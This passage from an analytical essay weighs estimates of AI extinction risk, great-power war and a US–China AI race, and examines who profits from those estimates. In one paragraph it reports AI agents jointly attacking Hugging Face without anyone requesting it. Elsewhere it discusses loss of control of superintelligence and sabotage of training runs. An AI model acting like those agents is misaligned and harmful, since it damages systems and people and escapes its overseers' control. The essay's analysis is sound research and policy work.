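The choice of respondents has a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme case. Before an event on the subject at Harvard, attendees answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Self-selection is only part of the explanation, because the researchers had answered more than two years earlier and the Harvard question included the word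 "unimpeded". But few people who consider the danger imaginary would attend such an event or build a career around it, and the summit's respondents had already chosen to spend their careers on threats to humanity's survival.

Only about a tenth of those invited responded to AI Impacts' survey, and it is harder to say which way this selection affects its figures. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is silly may ignore the invitation. On the other hand, AI Impacts believes its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, and some of the gravest warnings have come from employees of those companies. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

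Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors said 60 to 80 per cent, others called the risk low, and a third group said that too little is known to make an estimate. A median of the numerical estimates would leave out the third group.

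Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. Depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The version closest to misalignment asked about humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10 per cent. The median was 5 per cent when the question covered AI advances of every kind, although that broader risk includes loss of control and so cannot be less probable. Different researchers answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a particular way for things to go wrong probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

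People often change the wording again when they repeat the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described AI Impacts' median as a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all". The surveyed researchers had answered a question that also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive.

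Earlier estimates can also influence later ones. Before the tournament's participants made their forecasts, they received a list of seven earlier estimates and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5 per cent. The experts' eventual median of 3 per cent may partly reflect that list. Kauk found a similar pattern when he put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median was 10 per cent, and nine in ten answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Nearly a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written.

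Estimates of 10 per cent are now common. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton agreed that 10 per cent within a decade was not unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Agreement among people who read one another's estimates, and models trained on all of them, is not independent confirmation.

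### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. If a forecaster announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, people would ask for evidence, and a probability of AI catastrophe deserves the same treatment. They think a forecaster could justify such a number in three ways, and that all three fail here:

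1. **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
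2. **A theory.** Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but scientists can estimate the chance. They know how often small asteroids strike, can extrapolate to large ones, and can calculate how much dust an impact would throw up. There is no comparable theory of how companies, governments and superintelligent machines will behave.
3. **A track record.** People might trust an unexplained forecast from someone who is usually right. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event unlike any other, and the usual ways of scoring forecasts barely detect exaggerated small probabilities.

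They use a thought experiment to support the point about scoring. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent, even when the truth is one in a million. Showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with another. A forecaster who says 1 per cent for AI extinction could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten thousand and still have an excellent record.

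The tournament's results support the general claim about track records, since short-term accuracy was not associated with any particular view of long-term risk. The thought experiment is less conclusive. It shows that a forecaster could exaggerate a tiny risk without anyone noticing, but whether the risk from AI is tiny is disputed.

The summer's attack on Hugging Face by some 700 OpenAI agents shows that AI agents can jointly do serious harm that nobody requested. It does not provide the missing reference class, however, because it cannot be used to estimate how often such agents would defeat every human attempt to stop them, which a catastrophe would require.

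One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development because they expect restrictions to increase existential risk, but that expectation is also a forecast about an event with no reference class. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high. I think the reply succeeds against their advice on restrictions, though it doesn't make the probability estimates more reliable.

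Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. They discuss only why estimates might be too high, because people who want to restrict others' freedom rely on high estimates and owe the public a justification. They add that if anyone argued for restrictive policies from low estimates, possible underestimates would need the same scrutiny. The case for dominance comes close to arguing this way. Its advocates want to deny chips to other countries and to build a machine that could endanger everyone, and their argument requires that the danger from their own haste be tolerable. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, they owe the public a justification too.

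### Mean and median in a chain of probabilities

Scoring rules may also affect what an uncertain forecaster reports. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a forecaster with a wide range of values in mind scores best by reporting the mean of that range, while the median may be closer to what most people would call a belief. The mean and median can differ greatly when an estimate is the product of several uncertain numbers. Carlsmith made a well-known estimate of this kind in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, multiplying the probabilities of six steps to get about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

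A simpler chain with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an analyst thinks a catastrophe requires four steps. Someone builds superintelligence, it has goals its developers did not intend, they release it anyway, and nobody manages to regain control. For each step she cannot decide whether the probability is 20 or 80 per cent, so she gives the two values equal weight. If her doubts about the steps are independent, there are sixteen equally likely combinations:

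| Steps with the higher value | Combinations out of 16 | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.16% |
| One | 4 | 0.64% |
| Two | 6 | 2.56% |
| Three | 4 | 10.24% |
| Four | 1 | 40.96% |

The median is 2.56 per cent and the mean is 6.25 per cent. The worst combination contributes two fifths of the mean, but the median would stay the same even if that combination made catastrophe certain. An expected-loss calculation should use the mean, because it has to count bad cases in proportion to how bad they are. If the loss from misalignment is 100, as in the earlier example, using the mean instead of the median raises the expected loss from about 2.6 to 6.3, an increase larger than the 2.4 points by which dominance won.

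Her doubts about the four steps may not be independent, however. If alignment is much harder than she hopes, both unintended goals and a failure to regain control become more likely. In the extreme case, where either all four steps have the higher value or all four have the lower one, the mean rises to 20.56 per cent, even though her estimate for each step is unchanged. An analyst who multiplies four best guesses of 50 per cent and reports 6.25 per cent has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that errors in the four guesses are independent.

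Reporting a survey involves a related choice, between the mean and the median. For AI Impacts' 2023 question, the mean was 16.2 per cent and the median was 5 per cent. Someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, but someone who suspects that the highest answers are careless may prefer the median. A writer can therefore quote the mean to alarm readers or the median to calm them without misreporting the survey.

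### Estimates for each policy

None of the questions compared above specifies who leads in AI, so the answers don't show how much m differs between dominance and restraint. LEAP comes closest, with separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress, but either pace could occur under an American lead or under an agreement with China.

A few people have made their estimates conditional on policy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Readers would also need his estimate of the risk with a slowdown to know how much he thinks it would help.

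Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay saw a problem with any such comparison. An astronomer can estimate the danger from an asteroid if humans do nothing, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. The reader concluded that probabilities were useless here. It seems better to conclude only that a forecaster has to compare two described policies, since no one expects a world with AI and no precautions.

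Researchers could make that comparison directly with a survey. Each respondent would estimate the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI by 2100, first if the United States adopts a policy of staying two years ahead of China, and then if the two countries agree to pace development and inspect each other's data centres. The difference between the two answers would show how much the respondent thinks the choice of policy changes the risk.

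The question would need careful wording, because asking about a world in which the United States has a large lead is different from asking about a decision to pursue one. A respondent might consider such a world fairly safe because they assume the United States would be far ahead only if China had never tried to compete. But when the United States decides whether to pursue a lead, it faces the risk that China does compete and that the United States cuts its own safety work to stay ahead.

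## Estimates of great-power war and of a rival's dominance

Great-power war, unlike loss of control of a superintelligence, has happened many times, so an analyst can start estimating its probability, w, from the historical record. Dividing the number of wars in some period by the number of years gives an annual rate. This method works only if the rate is stable, and scholars disagree about whether it is, because the great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945 but, on the usual count, have not fought one another since.

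There is no such record for estimating r, the probability of a rival's dominance. Estimates depend mainly on what people believe about the Chinese government's abilities and intentions.

### Trend or luck

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined. Great powers used to fight one another in most decades, and a much smaller share of the world's people now dies in battle. Pinker credits democracy, trade, international organisations and a growing revulsion against war, and gives little credit to nuclear weapons. If he is right, a rate of great-power war calculated from the nineteenth century is too high for the twenty-first.

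In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether an unchanging process could have produced the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The sizes of wars vary enormously, so even an unchanging process produces terrible decades and long quiet periods. Of the 24 deadliest wars in his data, 19 began in the 117 years up to 1939 and five in the 64 years after that. If those 24 wars had been scattered at random over the whole period, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of five or fewer falling in the last 64 years. This is weak evidence of a decline, and it is weaker still because people chose the dividing line after seeing where the wars fell. Clauset estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could confidently distinguish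 it from chance.

His result doesn't show that the peace *is* luck. With so few large wars, a test can easily miss a real decline.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found no general decline over two centuries in either how often states start to use force against each other or how far their wars escalate. Conflicts started less often after the Cold War, but the rate had risen before then. He attributes these changes to the rise and fall of international orders, which reduce fighting among their members but make fighting between rival orders more likely. On his theory, an American-led AI coalition might keep the peace among its members and still raise the risk of war with China.

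### What eighty years without a war can rule out

Anyone who sets the older wars aside and uses only the period since 1945 has about 80 years and, on the usual count, no wars. It is tempting to conclude that the annual risk must be tiny. A short calculation shows how little the 80 years establish:

1. Suppose great-power wars arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per year. The probability of no war in T years is then e^(−λT).
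2. Find the rate at which 80 years without a war would happen only 5 per cent of the time. This means solving e^(−80λ) = 0.05, which gives λ = 3/80, or about 3.75 per cent a year.
3. At that rate, the probability of at least one war in the next 20 years is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53 per cent.

The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 3.75 per cent, meaning that at any higher rate, a peace this long would occur less than one time in twenty. Much lower rates also fit the record, as the table shows.

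| Annual rate | Chance of 80 years without a war | Chance of a war in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 18% |
| 2% | 20% | 33% |
| 3.75% | 5% | 53% |

An analyst who needs a single number has to add an assumption. If she starts by treating every annual probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, an approach that goes back to Laplace, she calculates from the 80 years a 20 per cent chance of war in the next 20. If she starts with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, which gives more weight to low rates, she gets 11 per cent. The choice of starting point alone creates this nine-point gap, which is larger than the three-point difference in w between dominance and restraint in the worked example.

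The count of zero is also open to question. The United States and China, the two countries at issue here, fought each other in Korea from the autumn of 1950 until the armistice of July 1953, and Soviet pilots flew against American ones. Pinker notes that many political scientists do not count China as a great power until after that war. Counting it as one during the war gives one great-power war in 80 years, which raises the upper limit to 5.9 per cent a year, or 69 per cent over 20 years. The average rate of one war per 80 years gives 22 per cent over 20 years.

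Rendall and colleagues call it a "statistical near-certainty" that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. Any constant annual risk above zero makes failure nearly certain eventually, but it may take a very long time. At 0.5 per cent a year, the cumulative chance of a war takes 139 years to pass one half, and a government choosing an AI policy is concerned with the next ten or twenty years.

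Assuming a constant rate is a bigger problem for this debate than the shortage of wars. If fear of nuclear retaliation has kept the peace since 1945, and superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, the past 80 years are weak evidence about the risk of war when one country is close to building superintelligence. An advocate of dominance cannot easily claim both that AI will overcome nuclear deterrence and that deterrence will keep w low while the United States builds the AI.

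### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can consider things that a count of past wars leaves out, such as China's military build-up. Their answers vary greatly with the event they are asked about. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research organisation, surveys foreign-policy experts about conflicts that might break out or get worse in the coming year. CFR reports that in the survey for 2026, the experts rated an armed confrontation in the South China Sea as low in likelihood but high in impact on American interests, and also warned of a crisis between China and Taiwan. On CFR's scale, "low" means improbable to highly unlikely, and "moderate" means an even chance. Only the South China Sea confrontation and American strikes in Mexico were rated low, so the experts must have given the Taiwan crisis at least even odds. This is not a forecast of war, since a crisis can end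 without fighting.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have in the past put the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2035 at 16 per cent, and the chance of a fight between them that kills more than 100 people before 2050 at 53 per cent. The sinking of one destroyer could meet the second condition, so someone who reports that forecasters "expect a US–China conflict" could be quoting the 53 per cent accurately and still badly mislead readers about the danger.

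Wars that kill a large part of humanity are at the other extreme. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel estimated the chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put this chance at 15 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, five points above the figure for AI-related catastrophes. These estimates do not include a separate figure for great-power war. A nuclear war that began over an AI project might count as both a great-power war and an AI-related catastrophe, and a war over Taiwan could kill millions without coming near the threshold of about 800 million deaths.

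*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* offers some evidence on how far to trust such forecasts. It compares predictions that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 with events up to 25 years later. The specialists were better at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but no better at predicting changes to national borders, and accuracy fell faster over time for borders. The specialists' advantage on proliferation disappeared when the paper recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022, so forecasters can look accurate for decades because a rare disaster happened not to occur.

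A forecast of war also includes wars that aren't over AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay by a writer who claims no expertise on China, argues that a conflict could start before either government takes AGI very seriously. China is building special barges for landing troops and has rehearsed landings with civilian ferries. If most of the danger comes from a conflict like this, much of w is the same under dominance and restraint, so the comparison between them depends on how much a bid for AI dominance would add.

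### Why a bid for dominance might start a war

Katzke and Futerman derive the added danger from the advocates' own premises. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments understand this and care most about survival, then China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It could not wait to see how the United States used the finished system, because by then its nuclear weapons might no longer protect it. An advantage that left those weapons effective would not be decisive. Any attack would therefore have to come before the project was complete.

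Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid this danger. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but that is hard to imagine for one that needs enormous data centres. Or China might expect to win, in which case American victory is far from assured. They think that a rival without any of these reasons to wait might try a limited attack with hacking, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that Washington would not risk a full nuclear war in reply.

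Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from a similar fear but reach a more hopeful conclusion. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is the executive whose newspaper advertisement urged the new president to win the "AI War". They favour competing with China but reject a government project to monopolise superintelligence. They argue that such a project would endanger China whether the United States kept control of the system or lost it, so China "would not sit idle". They expect China to begin with spying and hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, China could openly attack cooling systems and power plants, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

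The three think this threat could keep the peace. If each power knows the other can wreck its project, neither gains by attempting a monopoly, much as neither superpower could gain by starting a nuclear war. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, and recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. They doubt that a country could escape the threat by building underground, since a buried data centre might take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

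The costs from the worked example show when a rival would have reason to act. There, a rival's dominance scored 40 and great-power war 20. Let China use the same scores, with the United States as the rival. Let a be the chance it gives to American dominance if it does nothing, f the chance that an attack would prevent this, and v the chance that the attack would lead to war. An attack is worthwhile for China if a × f × 40 is greater than v × 20. Here are two cases with invented numbers:

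- **Hidden sabotage** works 20 per cent of the time and leads to war 4 per cent of the time. It pays once China puts the chance of American dominance above 10 per cent.
- **A missile strike on data centres** works half the time and leads to war 60 per cent of the time. It pays only above 60 per cent.

Sabotage would therefore start early, on fairly weak evidence, and missile strikes would come late, if at all. But a campaign of sabotage involves many acts. If each of twenty acts independently carried a 4 per cent chance of war, the total chance of war would be 56 per cent. The deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe works best if the threat alone is enough and states rarely have to carry it out.

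Each of the main doubts about preventive attack implies a different value for one of these numbers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear powers could find countermeasures to superintelligence. This is a reason for a low a, because a Chinese leader who expects his missiles to remain usable has much less to fear from an American lead. Rendall and colleagues add that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might not stop a project, which is a reason for a low f.

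The largest doubt is about how bad a war would be. Rendall and colleagues judge that nuclear-armed states would hesitate to attack, citing a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. It is hard to imagine either superpower going to war over the other's data centres while the work inside them looks harmless. The arithmetic also favours restraint if China scores a war with a nuclear power at 100 instead of 20. A missile strike would then never be worthwhile, even if American dominance were certain, because the strike's expected harm of 60 would exceed the 20 it could prevent. Hidden sabotage would be worthwhile only if China thought American dominance more likely than not.

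Rendall and colleagues still take the risk seriously. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do the same if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. Taiwan makes this more likely, since it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute. They also point out that unfounded fears can start wars. Fearon may be right that no AI could disarm China, but a Chinese general who believes one could would still be quick to act in a crisis.

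A race could also lead to war without a deliberate decision to stop the other side's project. Militaries that automate their forces leave leaders less time to think, and a country that is falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a partial precedent. Rendall and colleagues also describe a government that enters a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already broken into its systems. Both governments might expect to win, because outsiders find it hard to judge how good a country's AI is.

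These arguments make it plausible that a bid for dominance would raise w while it lasts, but they don't establish by how much. Restraint carries a similar risk. If China and the United States agreed to pace development and one found evidence of a secret project by the other, it would have the same fear and less time to respond. The value of w under restraint therefore depends heavily on how reliably each side could inspect the other. No historical case can test the advocates' hope that a secure lead would bring peace, because no country has ever been able to disable a nuclear rival's deterrent.

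### Is China racing?

The case for accepting these dangers is that China is itself trying to dominate AI. But r also depends on whether China would reach superintelligence first and whether it would gain a decisive advantage from it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China wants dominance, a 20 per cent chance that it would then reach superintelligence first, and a 50 per cent chance that this would give it a decisive advantage. Her estimate of r is the product of the three, or 4 per cent. If a new intelligence report convinces her that China certainly wants dominance, r rises to 10 per cent, still well short of the certainty that phrases like "the AI race" suggest.

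In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes the first step. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors believe the story, and others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying has come from the technology industry.

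He finds it plausible that AI could reach a point past which the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which he lists this among the assumptions behind the strong version of the race scenario, along with AI being able to speed up AI research. One can agree with him about China and still think that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others.

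People who debate China's aims often move between evidence of what China can do, what its leaders want, and what they announce. A country may not want to do everything it can, and governments sometimes conceal their aims.

The evidence on capability now supports the advocates of dominance more than it did. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the best American and Chinese models on a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The American lead fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. However, votes on chatbot answers are a poor measure of the ability to do AI research, and ChinaTalk and Parrack estimate wider gaps, in months and in computing power. Chinese developers also rely on American models, which helps them stay close behind efficiently but does little to help them overtake.

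The third phase of China's national semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. This is strong evidence that China wants to make its own advanced chips, but weaker evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence. A government that feared American export controls and wanted chips only for phones, cars and ordinary weapons would have reason to build the same factories.

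China publishes its AI policies, but its intentions are harder to determine. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 concentrates on adoption, and aims for AI agents and smart devices to be very widely used by 2027 and nearly universal by 2030. The first plan is plainly about leadership, but neither sets superintelligence as a goal. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or AI that is useful for many purposes. An American analyst who already expects a race will tend to translate it as AGI.

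The clearest Chinese statements about superintelligence come from companies. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established technology firms that explicitly aim to build it, and cite a Bloomberg report that its chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The Chinese state has many ways to direct a company that succeeds, even if the company's ambitions are not the government's. This is increasingly true of the US government as well, and most American superintelligence projects also belong to private firms.

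On 14 September 2026 China published an updated framework for AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, an official standards body wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The document warns of a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI, and calls for vigilance in case the technology develops faster than humans can foresee or control.

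A critic of the race story can cite this as evidence that Chinese officials worry about losing control, which would make them less likely to rush. But it also shows that at least some of them understand how a small lead might become a large one. On Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a government that understands this is more likely to race if it thinks it can win, and to consider an attack if it thinks it will lose. A standards document can't show which of these lessons, if either, China's leaders have drawn.

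Rendall and colleagues therefore look at China's behaviour, and find neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. This is better evidence than speeches, because Chinese companies that publish their models for anyone to download give away some of the lead that a racing government would want to protect. The evidence could change quickly, though. If leading Chinese researchers stopped publishing, or the state took over the largest data centres for a single project, the estimated probability that China is racing should rise sharply, whatever its diplomats said.

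American conduct is just as hard to interpret from Beijing. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But Washington has relaxed some export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently raced either. Quoting only the commission to show that the US is racing would be about as selective as quoting only Alibaba to show that China is.

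### How an estimate can come true

A mistaken estimate of a rival's intentions can change those intentions. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to start if Americans come to believe there is a race and act on that belief.

Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, the United States does better to hold back if it puts the chance that China will do the same above one third. Suppose China would hold back as long as the United States did. If the United States puts the chance of this at 50 per cent, it holds back. If alarming reports then lower its estimate to 30 per cent, it races. China then races too, because mutual restraint is no longer possible and racing is better for it than holding back alone. US officials conclude that the reports were right, even though China raced only because the United States did.

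A mistaken warning about China's AI effort can later look correct if the American response to it leads China to do more. An intelligence agency that checks its forecasts against events would even score the warning as accurate. This seriously weakens any argument that cites China's growing effort as proof of earlier warnings, since part of that effort may be a response to American export controls and talk of winning.

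Too much trust can also do harm. The example assumes that China prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. If it does not, American restraint would let it race alone. An official in Washington therefore needs to estimate both whether China is racing now and whether it would stop if the United States did. The choice between dominance and restraint depends more on the second estimate, but most of the public evidence is about whether China is racing now.

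The response to Amodei's proposal of September 2026 gave a small indication of how Beijing interprets American moves. The Straits Times reported that an editorial in the state-owned China Daily treated his call for a slowdown, and other American executives' support for it, as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The newspaper has its own reasons to say so, and the editorial also urged the two countries to cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. But if Chinese leaders share this view of the proposal, a plan meant partly to make AI safer could strengthen their belief that the United States is seeking hegemony and give them more reason to race.

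## Who supplies the estimates and what they stand to gain

China Daily accused American executives of serving themselves, a charge that fits nearly everyone in this debate, including the newspaper's owner. Most people who publish estimates of the risk of Chinese dominance or misalignment work for an organisation that would gain if others believed them. The gain may be money, authority, votes or donations. An organisation with such an interest can still be sincere.

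### The race story and the people who used it

In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim trace the story of an AI race with China from 2017 to 2025. They examine how the technology industry told this story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and which policies the industry wanted. Liu presents much of their evidence in an article for Transformer.

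The story took hold after China's State Council published its AI plan in 2017. In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about a consultancy's misuse of his users' data. He warned them that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. His notes for the hearing, which Abiri (2025) quotes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found the same argument in campaigns against a data-protection law, antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. None of these disputes concerned superintelligence, and the argument was useful to the industry before most officials in Washington took AGI seriously.

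Military suppliers used warnings about China to ask for more spending. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period, Transformer reports, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale a deal worth $249 million. Both companies profited from a policy they had promoted, but it is unclear whether their warnings caused the increase. The Pentagon also wanted a larger budget, and defence secretary Mark Esper had been warning about China's ambitions since 2019.

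A national commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, made a similar case in 2021. Transformer describes its membership as "stacked with industry insiders". According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, the commission warned that without action the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade. It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with commercial suppliers.

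Liu's history also shows the idea of an AI race being used to support opposite policies. Under President Biden, officials thought the first country to reach AGI might dominate the rest, and they restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Under President Trump, several senior advisers doubted that AGI was near, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "a distraction". The talk of a race continued, but with a different goal. David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's "AI czar", said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". He argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

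Companies' opinions of the chip controls fit what they buy and sell. Nvidia, which designs the chips, calls the controls "misguided". It also promotes "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should build its own AI, and many countries would need Nvidia's chips to do so. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants the controls tightened. Both companies can read the same public evidence about China, so comparing them is more informative than looking at either one alone. But the comparison does not prove that their interests caused their opinions. Amodei may have built Anthropic to suit beliefs he already held.

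### What developers asked for

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and the replies are the best primary record of how developers connect China with their own business. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University with an affiliation at Yale, read several of them alongside officials' speeches. He found in them the argument that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and he calls it "Regulation Sacrifice." He thinks it depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow developers down a great deal, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

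OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked Congress to override state laws on the most advanced models. Amazon wrote that "open markets" best served economic and security interests. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that an energy shortage might push developers overseas, where authoritarian governments were already courting them.

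Anthropic and OpenAI also asked to work more closely with government on security, including through federal teams that could assess powerful models quickly. These requests complicate the view that the companies simply wanted deregulation. Such teams could burden developers, but they would also give the companies a close relationship with an important customer.

OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, by Liu's count, and brought it into every proposal. One proposal was to relax the copyright rules that limit what developers can use to train their models. Chinese developers might use the same books without paying, which is an argument for relaxing the rules, but doing so would save OpenAI the cost of licences whatever China did.

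Opponents of state AI regulation have made the same argument. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*. This argument can be used against almost any rule, because almost any rule causes some delay. The campaigns did not estimate how much a particular rule would slow American developers, or how much that delay would raise r, the probability of a rival's dominance. A legislator would need both estimates to judge whether the rule is worth the delay.

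### Investors and governments

Aschenbrenner is unusual because he turned his forecast into an investment. Shortly after publishing Situational Awareness, which called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy, he started a hedge fund of the same name. Transformer reported in 2026 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres, so he profits if governments and companies follow his advice. But a sincere believer might have bought the same shares, and the fund also gives him a reason to be accurate, because he loses money if the boom fails to come. The fund's returns test his prediction that spending on AI would soar, but not his claim that American dominance would make the world safer, since chip companies could prosper until a catastrophe happened.

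Other investors have put money into politics. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on American elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Some officials came from the companies that benefit. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, was a managing director at Scale AI. Transformer describes Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. But people in both parties, including some without such connections, are also concerned about China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country that falls behind China in AI will "fall behind everywhere".

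The American government also openly states its own interest. The AI Action Plan begins by saying that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". An official who expects to exercise that power is badly placed to judge how much it would harm everyone else. This affects the expected-loss formula's estimate of H, the loss from one's own nation's hegemony, as well as its probabilities. An American planner who sets H at zero may be patriotic and honest, but zero is also the most convenient estimate for that planner.

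Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing, though the evidence is thinner because policy debates there are secret. President Xi Jinping has told officials to take "the high ground" in critical AI technologies. China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony". In 2023 regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service before launch, but kept security assessments and strict content rules. Chinese developers may therefore have gained from talk of a race in much the same way as American ones.

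### The dispute of September 2026

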